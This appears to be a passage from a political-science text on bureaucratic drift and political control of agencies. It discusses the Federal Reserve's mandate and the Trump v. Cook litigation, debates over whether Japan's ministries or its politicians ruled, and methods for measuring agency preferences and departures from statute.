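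In an April 2025 lecture, Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, complained of "institutional drift" at the Fed. He argued that it had strayed into climate and social questions, encouraged government borrowing by buying so much debt, and failed to keep prices stable. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the Fed's bond purchases had enriched people who already owned assets and blurred the line between monetary policy and government spending. He wanted a review of the whole institution and proposed that other agencies lead bank supervision.

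Both had an interest in the matter, since Warsh was a candidate to lead the Fed and Bessent's department pays less on its debt when interest rates are low. Their objection to bond purchases does not depend on their motives, because buying mortgage securities favours some borrowers over others. The claim that side projects caused the inflation is weaker, because inflation rose in nearly every rich country in 2021 and 2022, regardless of its central bank's position on climate change.

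### Who widened the mandate?

Some of this growth was the banks' idea, but legislatures ordered or paid for a good deal of it.

| Change | Who started it | What elected politicians did |
|---|---|---|
| ECB supervises large banks, from 2014 | EU governments | Ordered it by law |
| ECB buys government bonds | ECB | German parliament accepted its reasons |
| ECB favours greener companies | ECB | European Parliament encouraged it |
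| Fed lends to companies and cities, 2020 | Fed and Congress | Congress funded it, then ended it |
| Fed buys mortgage securities | Fed | Congress left the law unchanged |
| Fed joins a climate network of central banks, 2020 | Fed | Republicans objected but passed no law |

The Fed left the climate network in January 2025. Its chairman, Jerome Powell, had said in 2023 that the Fed would not make climate policy without explicit legislation.

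Where politicians did nothing about the bond purchases, their silence is as hard to interpret as it was in the Federal Trade Commission's case. They may have approved of the purchases, or been glad that somebody else took responsibility for them.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed tests for giving power to independent agencies in *Unelected Power* (2018). A legislature should delegate only if it can state a clear goal that the public broadly agrees on, and politicians would have trouble keeping a promise to pursue that goal themselves. The agency's tools should be likely to work, and it should not make large choices about who gains and who loses. The legislature must also be able to follow and debate what the agency does.

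Setting interest rates to control inflation passes these tests fairly well, although rate changes also help some people and hurt others. Favouring greener companies does badly, because the public disagrees about climate policy and the inflation-bias argument is no reason to keep the decision from politicians. Emergency lending passes more easily when the legislature has set its terms in advance, as Congress did in 2010.

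Large bond purchases are the hardest case to judge. Central bankers argue that their goal is still narrow and that near-zero interest rates forced them to use broader tools. A bank that refused to buy bonds might have failed at the one task it clearly had. Tucker's tests suggest that legislators should decide beforehand which assets the bank may buy and who bears any loss.

### Trump v. Cook

Under American law, Federal Reserve governors serve for fourteen years "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". On 25 August 2025 President Trump told Lisa Cook, a governor, that he was removing her over an accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook denied the accusation and sued. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*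 (2026).

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her case continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out three main holdings: courts can review whether a president had cause; the president must first give a governor notice and a chance to answer the charges, perhaps only in writing; and the for-cause protection is constitutional.

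The majority did not fully define "cause". Chief Justice Roberts rejected the government's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence is enough, but he also thought Cook's definition was too strict. The seriousness of the misconduct and its connection to the governor's duties both matter. He distinguished real unfitness from an effort to install a "more congenial" replacement. In the inflation model, such a replacement has to be ruled out because people who expect a more obliging banker will expect higher inflation.

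Roberts justified the exception to *Slaughter* by citing the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had set up outside presidential control. The comparison is loose, because private shareholders owned most of the First Bank and chose its directors. Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that the issue deserved more than a few paragraphs and pointed to a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The government had not challenged the protection in this case.

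The Court's reasoning also gives the Fed cause to be careful about wider powers. Jones Day (2026) notes that the Court left open how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors are protected from removal. The historical argument for that protection is about money, but the Fed also writes rules for banks and penalises those that break them, which looks much more like the work of the Federal Trade Commission.

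The Court did not decide whether Trump may remove Cook. In October the White House set up a committee to investigate her, which her lawyers called "demonstrably biased" (PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026)). It scheduled a hearing for 14 December. In November her lawyer said Cook would not attend without major changes (Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026)).

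### The Fed after Powell

Powell's term as chairman ended in May 2026, and Warsh, Trump's choice, succeeded him. In 2025 Warsh had argued for lower interest rates, which Trump was also demanding. But by Warsh's first meeting as chairman, in June, inflation had reached 4.2 percent, mostly because the war with Iran had raised fuel prices (OPB's *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged* (2026)). In July Trump said Warsh would like lower rates but had "a political board", according to PBS News.

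In September the Fed raised rates for the first time in three years, and Warsh suggested more increases could follow (CBS News, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*, 2026). In October it held them at 3.75 to 4 percent, though Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for another increase (Irwin, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*, 2026).

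The Fed has therefore raised rates when the president wanted them lowered. This is fairly good evidence that choosing the chairman does not give a president control of interest rates. The chairman has one of twelve votes on the committee that sets them, and five of the twelve belong to regional bank presidents, whom the president does not appoint. The increase is weaker evidence of Warsh's own independence, because with inflation at twice the target he might have wanted higher rates anyway. A clearer test of his independence would come if inflation fell and Trump still wanted lower rates than most of the committee did.

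Warsh has changed how the Fed works more than what it does. He appointed five task forces, on subjects including inflation, communications and the Fed's bond holdings, and in October he cut the number of policy meetings (Central Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026). He believes large bond holdings distort markets and push the Fed into decisions that belong to elected officials. Other Fed officials reply that the present system controls short-term rates very well, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026).

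The Fed still holds about $6.8 trillion in assets. It cannot sell much more without risking sudden jumps in short-term rates, because it now controls those rates with methods that depend on banks having plentiful reserves. Shrinking the holdings much further would require new methods and looser rules on how much emergency cash banks must keep. The task force's advice will probably reach the rate-setting committee in early 2027.

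## Japan's ministries and the politicians who regained control

After the Second World War, Japan's ministries lacked the legal protection that lets a central bank resist politicians, yet many observers thought they ran the country. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed continuously from 1955 to 1993, and for most of that time it held a majority in both chambers of parliament. In the smoke-limit model, an agency can drift only if some elected actor protects it. A united party that controls both chambers and the cabinet can correct any policy with a single law, so the model predicts almost no drift.

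### Johnson's case for rule by officials

The best-known argument that officials were in charge concerns the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which guided Japan's industrial growth. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, Johnson (1982) argued that elite officials made most major decisions, drafted virtually all laws and controlled the national budget. In his phrase, politicians reigned while officials ruled. He saw the politicians' main job as keeping interest groups from diverting the ministries from economic growth.

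Japan's politicians made officials look after groups whose votes the ruling party needed. Johnson (1987), in *Political Institutions and Economic Performance*, gives the example of rice. In 1983 the government was cutting most budget requests by 5 to 10 percent, but it still raised the price it paid farmers for rice.

Officials owed some of their power to their knowledge. Ministers seldom stayed much longer than a year, and the ministries resisted political appointments below them, so a new minister depended on career staff for facts and advice. Johnson thought ministers normally feared their officials. When he wrote, parliament had amended only one budget since 1955. *A Bureaucratic Hold on Japan*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, recalls that Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone promised President Reagan in 1986 that Japan would open its remaining markets. A middle-ranking foreign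 ministry official then told reporters that this was not the government's position.

The trade ministry also relied on "administrative guidance", in which officials ask a company to do something without ordering it to. A company could legally refuse, but it might need the same officials' approval for something else. Until 1964 the ministry decided who received foreign currency, and it also licensed technology imports. *Japanese Miracle* (Tyabji, 1984), a review of Johnson's book, reports that the American computer maker IBM could stay in Japan only if it sold its patented technology to Japanese firms and accepted guidance on how many computers it could market.

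Officials usually retired between 50 and 55, and many then took well-paid jobs in the industries they had overseen. The Japanese call this *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". As foreign pressure made Japan give up its trade controls in the 1960s, the ministry lost much of the legal power behind its guidance. Tyabji reports that the ministry then relied heavily on former officials who sat on company boards.

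Johnson thought that officials sometimes lost. Mitsubishi defied the trade ministry in the late 1960s by agreeing to a joint venture with the American carmaker Chrysler. Johnson also limited the period when politicians most clearly reigned while officials ruled to the years from 1955 to about 1972. Even in those years, rule by officials would not necessarily have meant drift, because the LDP also wanted rapid growth and may have been content to let the ministries pursue it.

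### Ramseyer and Rosenbluth's reply

*Japan's Political Marketplace* (Ramseyer and Rosenbluth, 1993) uses principal-agent theory to argue that officials were obeying the LDP, which kept the ministries' actions close to its own preferences. A blog summary, *Who rules Japan?*, lists several of the LDP's methods. The party could veto what officials did, controlled their promotion, and encouraged dissatisfied constituents to complain, much like the "fire alarms" in Congress. Some officials also hoped to become politicians, which gave them a reason to please the party.

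Retirement jobs matter in this account because they delay much of an official's reward. Suppose that for thirty years an official earns 10 a year less than a private firm would pay, but can expect 50 a year more than usual for ten years after retiring. By the end of that career, 500 depends on staying in the party's favour. If the party can block the retirement job, it has a strong threat that it may never need to use. If so, politicians' silence is not evidence that officials were in charge, just as a lack of hearings in Congress is consistent with both control and neglect.

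Ramseyer went further in a later paper with the economist Yoshiro Miwa, *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats*. They argue that voters did not want officials to direct the economy, so politicians seldom gave officials that power. They also re-examine a 1965 dispute in which the trade ministry told steelmakers to cut production and Sumitomo Metals refused. The ministry threatened to restrict Sumitomo's imports of coking coal. Miwa and Ramseyer conclude that Sumitomo won the dispute, which writers had long cited as proof of the ministry's power.

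If they are right, by the mid-1960s the ministry's guidance was weaker than its reputation suggested. Their argument is harder to apply to the 1950s, when few manufacturers could buy foreign machinery or materials unless the ministry allotted them the currency.

### Objections, and the test of 1993

Critics doubted that the LDP controlled bureaucrats' careers as firmly as Ramseyer and Rosenbluth claimed. According to The Japan Times (2014), each ministry had in effect chosen its own top officials, often by seniority. The ministries also arranged most retirement jobs, so an official who wanted one had to please colleagues at least as much as politicians. Ramseyer and Rosenbluth could answer that the ministries chose people they knew the party would accept, but that answer makes the theory hard to refute.

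The consumption tax is a problem for the view that Japan's ministries obeyed politicians. The Finance Ministry wanted a broad tax on sales from the 1970s onward. Voters hated the idea, and two LDP prime ministers tried and failed to introduce it before a third succeeded. The tax took effect in April 1989, and in July the party lost its majority in the upper house. The political scientist Junko Kato argued in a 1994 book that finance officials had won over LDP leaders by sharing their expertise with them. An obedient ministry would probably have dropped such an unpopular plan. However, the ministry could not impose the tax without the party's votes, so it had to persuade politicians rather than evade them.

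Politicians had also been gaining expertise. The political scientist B. C. Koh, cited in the reference series Country Studies, thought that members of the LDP's "policy tribes", groups of legislators who specialised in one field, often knew more about it than elite officials. Officials had to consult the party's policy council before drafting a law. Other scholars rejected Ramseyer and Rosenbluth's picture of the party itself. In *Japanese Politics*, Stockwin contrasts their book with one by Ellis Krauss and Robert Pekkanen (2011), which argues almost the opposite about party politics.

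The LDP split in June 1993, and after an election in July it lost office in August to a coalition of its opponents. Such a sudden change in principals could show whom the officials had been obeying. In December the new trade minister, Hiroshi Kumagai, forced out Masahisa Naito, a senior official whom many expected to become the ministry's top civil servant. The dismissal showed that ministers could use their formal power over officials' careers, but it caused an uproar because they had so rarely done so.

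The Finance Ministry kept pursuing its old aim of a higher consumption tax. In February 1994 Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa announced that a 7 percent "national welfare tax" would replace the 3 percent consumption tax. The ministry's top official had prepared the plan with one of the coalition's leaders, and other coalition parties had heard almost nothing about it. Hosokawa withdrew it within days.

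The tax plan fits Johnson's account better, and Naito's dismissal fits Ramseyer and Rosenbluth's. Neither is strong evidence, because the LDP was back in government after less than eleven months and several of the coalition's leaders had recently belonged to it. Officials had little time to adjust and good reason to expect the LDP to return. Ramseyer and Rasmusen, in *The Case for Managed Judges*, used the same upheaval to study judges' careers. A similar study of officials' careers would be a better test than these two episodes.

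### The failures of the 1990s

Parliament began to limit administrative guidance in November 1993, while the LDP was out of office. Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993) defines guidance as a request for "certain action or inaction" that is not a formal exercise of authority. Officials must now rely on a company's voluntary cooperation, and they may not punish it for refusing. They must also tell the company what they want, why, and who is responsible for the request. The company can ask them to put the request in writing.

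The ministries' reputation then collapsed. During the 1980s more than a thousand people with haemophilia had caught HIV from untreated blood products. The Health Ministry said it could not find its files on the infections, but a search ordered by a new minister, Naoto Kan, found them in 1996. The discovery showed how much the ministry's power had depended on controlling what politicians and the public could see.

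The Finance Ministry had supervised the banks through a property boom that ended in the early 1990s. In 1996 the government spent ¥685 billion on failed housing lenders, several of which had employed retired finance officials as executives. A large regional bank and one of the four biggest securities firms collapsed in November 1997. Two months later prosecutors raided the ministry and arrested inspectors who had accepted lavish entertainment from the banks they inspected. The government moved bank supervision to a new agency in 1998, and a new law gave the Bank of Japan more independence from the ministry.

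### Building up the prime minister's office

Ryutaro Hashimoto, prime minister from 1996 to 1998, planned the reorganisation that took effect in January 2001. It merged 22 ministries and agencies into 12, and the trade ministry became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It also created a Cabinet Office and an economic council under the prime minister (The Japan Times, 2019). Prime ministers gained an explicit right to put their own proposals to the cabinet, and ministers got more political deputies.

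Junichiro Koizumi, who became prime minister in April 2001, used the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy to set spending limits and plan the privatisation of the post office. Many in his own party, the LDP, opposed privatisation, so that year's reorganisation of the ministries strengthened him against LDP legislators as well as officials. A 1994 electoral law also strengthened him. It had replaced most multi-member districts, where LDP candidates ran against one another, with single-member ones. Candidates now needed the party's endorsement much more, and in 2005 Koizumi denied it to members who had voted against privatisation.

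The Democratic Party of Japan won the 2009 election after promising to end rule by officials. It abolished the meeting at which the ministries' top civil servants had settled the cabinet's business in advance, a practice that dated from the nineteenth century. Ministers and their political deputies were to make decisions among themselves. But they had little experience of government, and some tried to do detailed work that their staff could have done better. The ministries also had more trouble coordinating because their top officials no longer met. After the earthquake and nuclear disaster of March 2011, the government brought the officials together again to organise relief, and by that autumn they were meeting regularly.

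The LDP returned to power in December 2012 under Shinzo Abe. He kept the officials but took control of their careers. Since 1997 the prime minister's office had screened candidates for the highest posts, but the ministries still proposed the names. In May 2014 Abe opened the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, which covers about 600 senior officials, down to deputy bureau chiefs. The chief cabinet secretary, the prime minister's closest aide, lists candidates after a review of their suitability. Each minister proposes appointments from that list, and the prime minister takes part in approving them, according to the Tokyo Foundation.

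The new bureau is evidence against Ramseyer and Rosenbluth's view. If the LDP had already controlled promotions, it would have had much less reason to build a new system for controlling them. The two could reply that control had belonged to individual ministers and the policy tribes, and that Abe moved it to his own office. Either way, a prime minister could now make a ministry follow the government's policy more easily than before 1997.

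### The Moritomo affair

The drawbacks of this control became a public issue in 2017. The year before, the Finance Ministry's regional bureau in Osaka had sold state land appraised at ¥956 million to Moritomo Gakuen, a nationalist school operator, for ¥134 million. Officials justified the discount by citing the expense of removing buried waste. Moritomo had named Abe's wife, Akie, honorary principal of the planned school. *Backstory to Abe's Snap Election* recounts that the operator asked her for help in October 2015. An assistant replied by fax that she had approached the ministry but could not deliver what it wanted.

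In February 2017 Abe told parliament that he would resign if he or his wife, Akie, had been involved in the sale. Nobuhisa Sagawa, the official in charge of state property, testified that the ministry had not negotiated the price with the buyer beforehand and had discarded its records. Staff then changed the files to match his testimony. Japan Press Weekly, a Communist Party publication, reported that they altered about 300 entries in 14 documents and removed Akie Abe's name. They also deleted phrases describing the "exceptional nature" of the deal, according to The Japan Times (2018).

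The ministry admitted the falsification in March 2018. According to DW's *Japan's Finance Ministry admits to doctoring documents*, the finance minister said staff had altered the papers to match Sagawa's testimony. Toshio Akagi, a regional official who had objected when his superiors ordered him to change the files, took his own life that same month. In May the ministry also admitted that it had thrown away other records to hide the negotiations, and released more than 900 pages of them. Prosecutors did not indict Sagawa.

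Many Japanese explained the affair with the word *sontaku*, which means acting on a superior's unspoken wishes. The theory of congressional dominance depends on similar behaviour. But an official who anticipates a prime minister's wishes may, at worst, break the law and mislead parliament. A legislature gains little from a more obedient ministry if it obeys only the prime minister.

The evidence that officials acted on Abe's unspoken wishes is incomplete. The government's auditors found too little basis for the discount, which could reflect either favouritism or careless work. The ministry's own investigation concluded that Sagawa wanted to avoid hostile questions in parliament. Critics saw his promotion to head of the tax agency in July 2017 as a reward, although his recent predecessors had moved to the same job. The Health Ministry's missing files show that officials hid records long before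 the personnel bureau existed.

Akagi's widow, Masako, fought for years to see the documents. After a court overturned the ministry's refusal, the ministry began releasing more than 170,000 pages in April 2025, according to Jiji Press' *MOF Discloses 4th Set of Moritomo Documents* (2025). Katsunobu Kato, the finance minister who handled that year's releases, had been the first head of Abe's personnel bureau. The last set, released in April 2026, contained no specific instructions from Sagawa. This does little to settle the matter, because instructions can be given orally and officials can act on what they think their superiors want without being told.

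### The ministries in 2025 and 2026

The prime minister's office has used its power to pursue policies that individual ministries might have blocked. The Tokyo Foundation credits it with overcoming vested interests to bring Japan into talks on a Pacific trade agreement. The foundation also warns that those interests may now lobby the prime minister's office instead, and that officials' loyalties may have shifted there too.

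Parliament, too, has been less passive than in Johnson's day. The LDP and its ally lost their lower-house majority in October 2024, and opposition parties made the government revise its 2025 budget, the first time that had happened in 29 years. Early in 2025, protesters outside the Finance Ministry blamed it for high taxes and demanded its abolition. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, agreed with other parties to end a petrol surcharge that had begun as a temporary measure in 1974. In February 2026 the LDP won more than two thirds of the lower house, which left Takaichi much less dependent on opposition votes.

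Ministries are struggling to attract and keep staff. About 45,000 people applied to take the examination for elite posts in 1996, but about 12,000 did in the spring of 2025. The number of elite officials under 30 who resigned rose from 21 in fiscal year 2013 to 87 in 2019. Shimada, who worked in government for 33 years, blames the 2014 reform for "lackey-type relations", in which officials are deeply involved in policy but have little autonomy.

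Gailmard and Patty's model predicts something similar, because people who care about policy have less reason to become experts if they cannot influence it. But applications had already fallen by about half before the personnel bureau opened. Japan also has fewer young people than in 1996, and private firms offer them better pay and shorter hours. Officials often work late into the night preparing ministers' answers for parliament, and they would still have to do so if the ministries regained control of promotions.

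## How agency preferences and drift are measured

Scholars argued for decades about who governed Japan, partly because nobody had measured what its officials wanted. The American debates lacked the same kind of data. Weingast and Moran had ratings of how liberal the senators who oversaw the Federal Trade Commission were, but no ratings for the commission's staff.

To measure drift directly, a researcher needs three numbers on one scale: the policy the law intended, the policy the agency made and the policy the agency prefers. In the original smoke-limit example these are 40, 60 and 75. The drift is 20, the distance between the first two, although the agency's preference is 35 from what the law intended. The agency's preference helps explain why the drift occurred. An agency that wanted 40 might also set the limit at 60 because a new president insisted on it, which would be coalitional drift.

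Real statutes seldom contain a number, and officials do not state their ideal points. Most researchers have therefore tried to measure only what agencies prefer, not the other two numbers.

### Expert ratings

In 2006 the political scientists Joshua Clinton and David Lewis sent 37 experts, most of them political scientists, a list of 82 federal agencies and asked which ones had liberal or conservative policy views "due to law, practice, culture, or tradition" (Clinton and Lewis 2018, *Codebook for the Clinton-Lewis PA data*). Twenty-three experts replied. An answer of "liberal" counts as −1, "conservative" as 1 and "neither consistently" as 0.

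Some experts use the word "liberal" more freely than others, and a simple average of their ratings would ignore this. If one expert calls 60 of the agencies liberal and another only 10, the second expert's "liberal" is better evidence that an agency is far to the left. Clinton and Lewis (2007), in *Expert Opinion, Agency Characteristics, and Agency Preferences*, therefore used a statistical model that accounts for these differences and combines the ratings with objective facts about each agency.

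The model cannot correct mistakes that most of the experts share, and such mistakes are likely for obscure agencies such as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The scores are also not on the same scale as those for members of Congress. The word "law" in the question causes a further problem for studying drift, because experts may rate an agency as liberal because Congress gave it a liberal statute, even if the agency carries out that statute faithfully.

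Richardson, Clinton and Lewis (2017) point out that ideology is more naturally a trait of an agency's people than of the agency itself. They still measured agencies' ideological reputations among federal executives, because politicians may act on a reputation even if it is inaccurate. In February 2025 the political scientist Adam Bonica compared these scores with the second Trump administration's early layoffs and found that agencies with liberal reputations were more likely to face layoffs. This is evidence about how the administration chose its targets, but it does not show that those agencies' staff had departed from any law.

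### Asking officials how they would have voted

*Separated Powers in the United States* (Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues 2012) puts officials and legislators on one scale by asking officials how they would have voted in Congress. The answers come from the 2007–2008 survey in which federal executives also rated the influence of Congress and the White House. The questions covered 14 votes from 2006, seven from each chamber, on economic and social issues. The researchers left out votes on an agency's own work so that officials would have no tactical reason to hide their views.

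The method starts with votes in Congress. If the members who supported a bill were mostly conservative, the model finds the point on the scale that best divides them from the bill's opponents. In the invented example below, legislators A (at −0.7) and B (at 0.7) disagree on all four votes, and an official sides with each of them twice.

| Vote | Dividing point | Legislator A | Official | Legislator B |
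|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | liberal | conservative | conservative |
| 2 | −0.1 | liberal | conservative | conservative |
| 3 | 0.2 | liberal | liberal | conservative |
| 4 | 0.5 | liberal | liberal | conservative |

The official is to the right of −0.1 and to the left of 0.2, so somewhere near the middle. Real people are less consistent than this, and the model deals with that by using probabilities. The chance of a conservative answer is

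P = Φ(β(x − c))

where x is the person's position, c is the vote's dividing point, β measures how sharply the vote separates liberals from conservatives, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If β is 2 for every vote, someone at 0.05 would give the official's four answers about 25 percent of the time. Someone at B's position would give them about 5 percent of the time, and someone at A's about 3 percent. The best estimate is therefore 0.05. Clinton and colleagues linked the two chambers through four bills on which both had voted, and placed President George W. Bush by his public positions.

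| Group, 2005–06 | Median position |
|---|---|
| House Democrats | −1.02 |
| Senate Democrats | −0.71 |
| Career executives | −0.05 |
| Whole Senate | 0.22 |
| Appointed executives | 0.30 |
| Whole House | 0.34 |
| Senate Republicans | 0.73 |
| President Bush | 0.85 |
| House Republicans | 0.86 |

Career executives were 0.35 to the left of appointees, less than a fifth of the distance between the two parties in the House. The National Labor Relations Board, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services were among the most liberal agencies. The military services and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security were the most conservative. Most agencies were to the left of the president and of the median member of each chamber, but few were as extreme as either party in Congress.

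An agency's score depends on how its executives' views are weighted. Suppose nine career executives average −0.2 and one appointee is at 0.6. A plain average puts the agency at −0.12, to the left of the Senate. Clinton and colleagues also weighted career executives and appointees by how much influence the agency's own executives thought each group had, and appointees received 56 percent of the weight on average. That weighting puts the agency at about 0.25, just to the right of the Senate. The two scores correlated at 0.70 across agencies, so the choice between them can change which agencies seem to disagree with Congress.

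Clinton and colleagues used these scores to test a prediction from Gailmard and Patty's model of slackers and zealots that contradicts the ally principle. In the model, an agency gets more discretion as its preferences move away from those of Congress, then less once the gap becomes too wide. Clinton and colleagues compared the length of about 200 laws, treating shorter laws as giving agencies more discretion, and found this pattern. Laws were about 3.5 percent shorter at the average gap than at no gap, and lengthened again as the gap approached its maximum. The evidence is weak because the differences are small and a law's length is a rough guide to discretion.

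The survey's main weakness is that its questions avoid each agency's own work. An official who writes pesticide rules may be liberal on taxes but cautious about regulating pesticides, and drift would occur in those rules. Clinton and colleagues warn that the answers do not necessarily show what officials would do if they had the power to make policy. The scores also cover only one period, late in a Republican presidency.

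### Campaign donations

Donation records cover many more years than a single survey. In *Federal employee unionization and presidential control of the bureaucracy*, Chen and Johnson (2014) began with contributions from people who listed a federal agency as their employer. Politicians who have served in Congress already have scores based on their votes. An official who gives $800 to a senator with a score of −0.4 and $200 to one with a score of 0.1 gets a score of −0.3, the average weighted by the amounts given.

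Some federal employees donate only to candidates who have never held federal office and so have no voting record. Chen and Johnson scored each such candidate using the scores of other federal employees who gave to the same campaign, then assigned that score to the donor (*Supplemental Appendix Describing Agency Ideology Estimates*). An agency's score is the average across its employees' contributions, weighted by the amount given.

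Estimating an agency's preferences from its employees' campaign donations assumes that people give to politicians they agree with, and that larger gifts tend to come from senior officials who have more influence on policy. *Why Do Bureaucrats Give?* (Limbocker 2016) questions the first assumption because federal employees may be giving to the person who will run their workplace. Donors are also a minority of staff and probably have stronger political views than their colleagues.

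Some of Chen and Johnson's scores, which run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), show these problems:

| Agency | Clinton, first term | Clinton, second term | Bush, first term | Bush, second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of the Army | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Department of Labor | −0.31 | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
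| Railroad Retirement Board | 0.43 | 0.33 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

The Railroad Retirement Board's staff is unlikely to have moved from one side of American politics to the other in a decade. The agency is small, so a few donors could produce the apparent change. The shift at the Department of Labor may be real, but it probably reflects the arrival of Bush's appointees more than any change among career staff.

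Campaign donations are better suited to studying individual appointees. In *Senate Gate-Keeping, Presidential Staffing of “Inferior Offices,” and the Ideological Composition*, Bonica, Chen and Johnson (2015) ask how much appointees' politics are affected by Senate vetting and by the president's power to fill lesser posts without Senate confirmation.

### Party registration and cost overruns

The largest study of officials' politics uses voter registration. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter files by name, age and place. They matched almost two million people, about two thirds of the employees in their data. Fifteen states do not record voters' party, so the company that sold the files estimated it for voters there.

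Democrats made up about 80 percent of political appointees under Clinton and Obama and about 30 percent under Bush and Trump. They made up about half of career staff overall, and that share barely changed from one president to the next. The share was around 70 percent at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Departments of Education and State, while the Departments of Agriculture and Transportation had roughly as many Republicans as Democrats. Appointees hold only about one in 400 positions, so every new president inherits many staff from the other party.

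To find out whether this affects the work, Spenkuch and colleagues then studied 15,187 procurement officers, who buy services and construction for the government, and more than a million of their non-defence contracts from 2004 to 2019. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party. This rules out differences in ability between Democratic and Republican officers as an explanation for the results.

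The average contract ran 18.6 percent over its initial cost. When the officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1 percent of the initial cost. Most of the effect came from contracts of at least $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more. Longer contracts also had longer delays. The pattern appeared both when Obama replaced Bush and when Trump replaced Obama, so it was not limited to one party or president.

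Officers did not get harder contracts or worse chances of promotion when the president was from the other party. Spenkuch and colleagues think the officers' morale fell. They support this with a government survey in which employees reported more effort when the president was from their likely party. The survey did not ask about party, so the researchers had to infer it from each employee's sex, minority status and department.

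If this interpretation is right, the overruns are mostly slack. When an officer monitors a builder less closely, the policy stays the same, but the road is finished later and at a higher price. The study is therefore good evidence that political disagreement lowers performance, but it does not show that officials used their discretion to pursue their own goals.

The data end in 2019, and the career workforce may no longer be so stable. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 federal employees had left that year and 68,000 had joined. If Democrats were more likely to leave, or the new hires are mostly Republicans, the party balance among career staff may now change with the president. Researchers could check this by matching newer personnel records to voter files. Morale will be harder to study because Kupor's office cancelled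 the 2025 round of the survey that Spenkuch and colleagues used.

### Analysing the text of rules

Rules and statutes are more direct evidence of policy than officials' opinions are. The simplest way to analyze their text is to count words. RegData, a project by the economists Omar Al-Ubaydli and Patrick McLaughlin, counts terms such as "must", "shall" and "prohibited" in federal regulations. A count can show that an agency's rules have grown, but a "must" that could close a factory counts the same as one that sets the size of a label.

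Other methods score a text by comparing its words with those in documents whose positions researchers already know. Suppose conservative speeches are scored 1 and liberal speeches −1, and a word appears 8 times per 10,000 words in the conservative speeches and 2 times per 10,000 in the liberal ones. Four fifths of its use is conservative, so the word scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a new document gets the average score of its words. This works poorly if the documents are of different kinds, because a technical rule may differ from its statute in nearly every word and still do what the statute requires.

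Language models can take more account of meaning. Gaël Le Mens and Aina Gallego asked several models to place political texts on a scale and averaged the answers. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* reports that the best models' scores correlated above 0.9 with scores from experts, paid coders or votes in legislatures. However, the texts were statements by politicians and parties, which are meant to reveal a position. A model might also recognise an agency's rule and base its answer on the agency's reputation. Researchers could reduce this risk by removing names and dates.

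To measure drift, it would be more useful to have a model compare each part of a rule with the part of the statute that authorises it, and have lawyers check a sample of the results. This method would still fail where the statute calls only for a "reasonable" limit, because Congress never chose a number to compare with the rule.

### From preferences to policy

An official who disagrees with a law may still carry it out from professional duty or fear of being overruled. Lewis and Richardson's *When Do Elections Matter?* (2019) used surveys of federal executives from 2007 and 2014 to study how responsive political appointees were to the president. Appointees in the most conservative agencies were less responsive under both Bush and Obama. Since Bush was also conservative, this suggests that shared views are not enough to secure obedience. Lewis and Richardson suggest that professional norms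 in military and law enforcement agencies may be part of the reason.

An agency may also neglect what Congress wants because it has too much to do. In *The Diversity of Delegation and Consequences for Bureaucratic Responsiveness*, Selin (2013) used executives' own reports and found that agencies with more policy areas were less responsive to Congress relative to the president, a difference that an ideology score would not explain.

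Other researchers measure what agencies do but compare it with something other than the law. Hudak (2011), in *Aiding and Abetting the President*, studied federal grants from 1996 to 2008 and found that an agency's ideology and its number of political appointees affected how much it favored states that mattered in presidential elections. This is evidence of presidential influence, but whether the agencies also departed from the statute depends on how much choice Congress gave them over where the money should go.

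Departures from the law are easiest to measure when the law contains a number. A 1985 study by two environmental policy institutes found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 14 percent of the deadlines in its statutes. But Congress had set more deadlines than the agency had the staff to meet, so most of the delay was probably not drift.

Food stamps allow a similar comparison in dollars. Each year, reviewers recalculate benefits for a sample of households under the legal rules. In fiscal year 2024, they found overpayments equal to 9.3 percent of benefits and underpayments equal to 1.7 percent. The difference could mean that officials are more generous than the law, but unreported income or ordinary mistakes would also produce it.

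Asylum decisions come closer to isolating officials' own preferences. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and all apply the same statute. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared judges in the same courts who heard applicants from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Judges' cases should be similar when courts assign them more or less at random. If these two judges' cases were similar, at least one judge's grant rate was more than 40 percentage points from whatever rate the law required.

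The comparison suggests that the judges' own outlook mattered, though it does not show which judge was further from the law, since nobody knows the correct rate. Nationally, female judges granted asylum in 54 percent of cases and male judges in 37 percent, a difference that nothing in the statute would explain.

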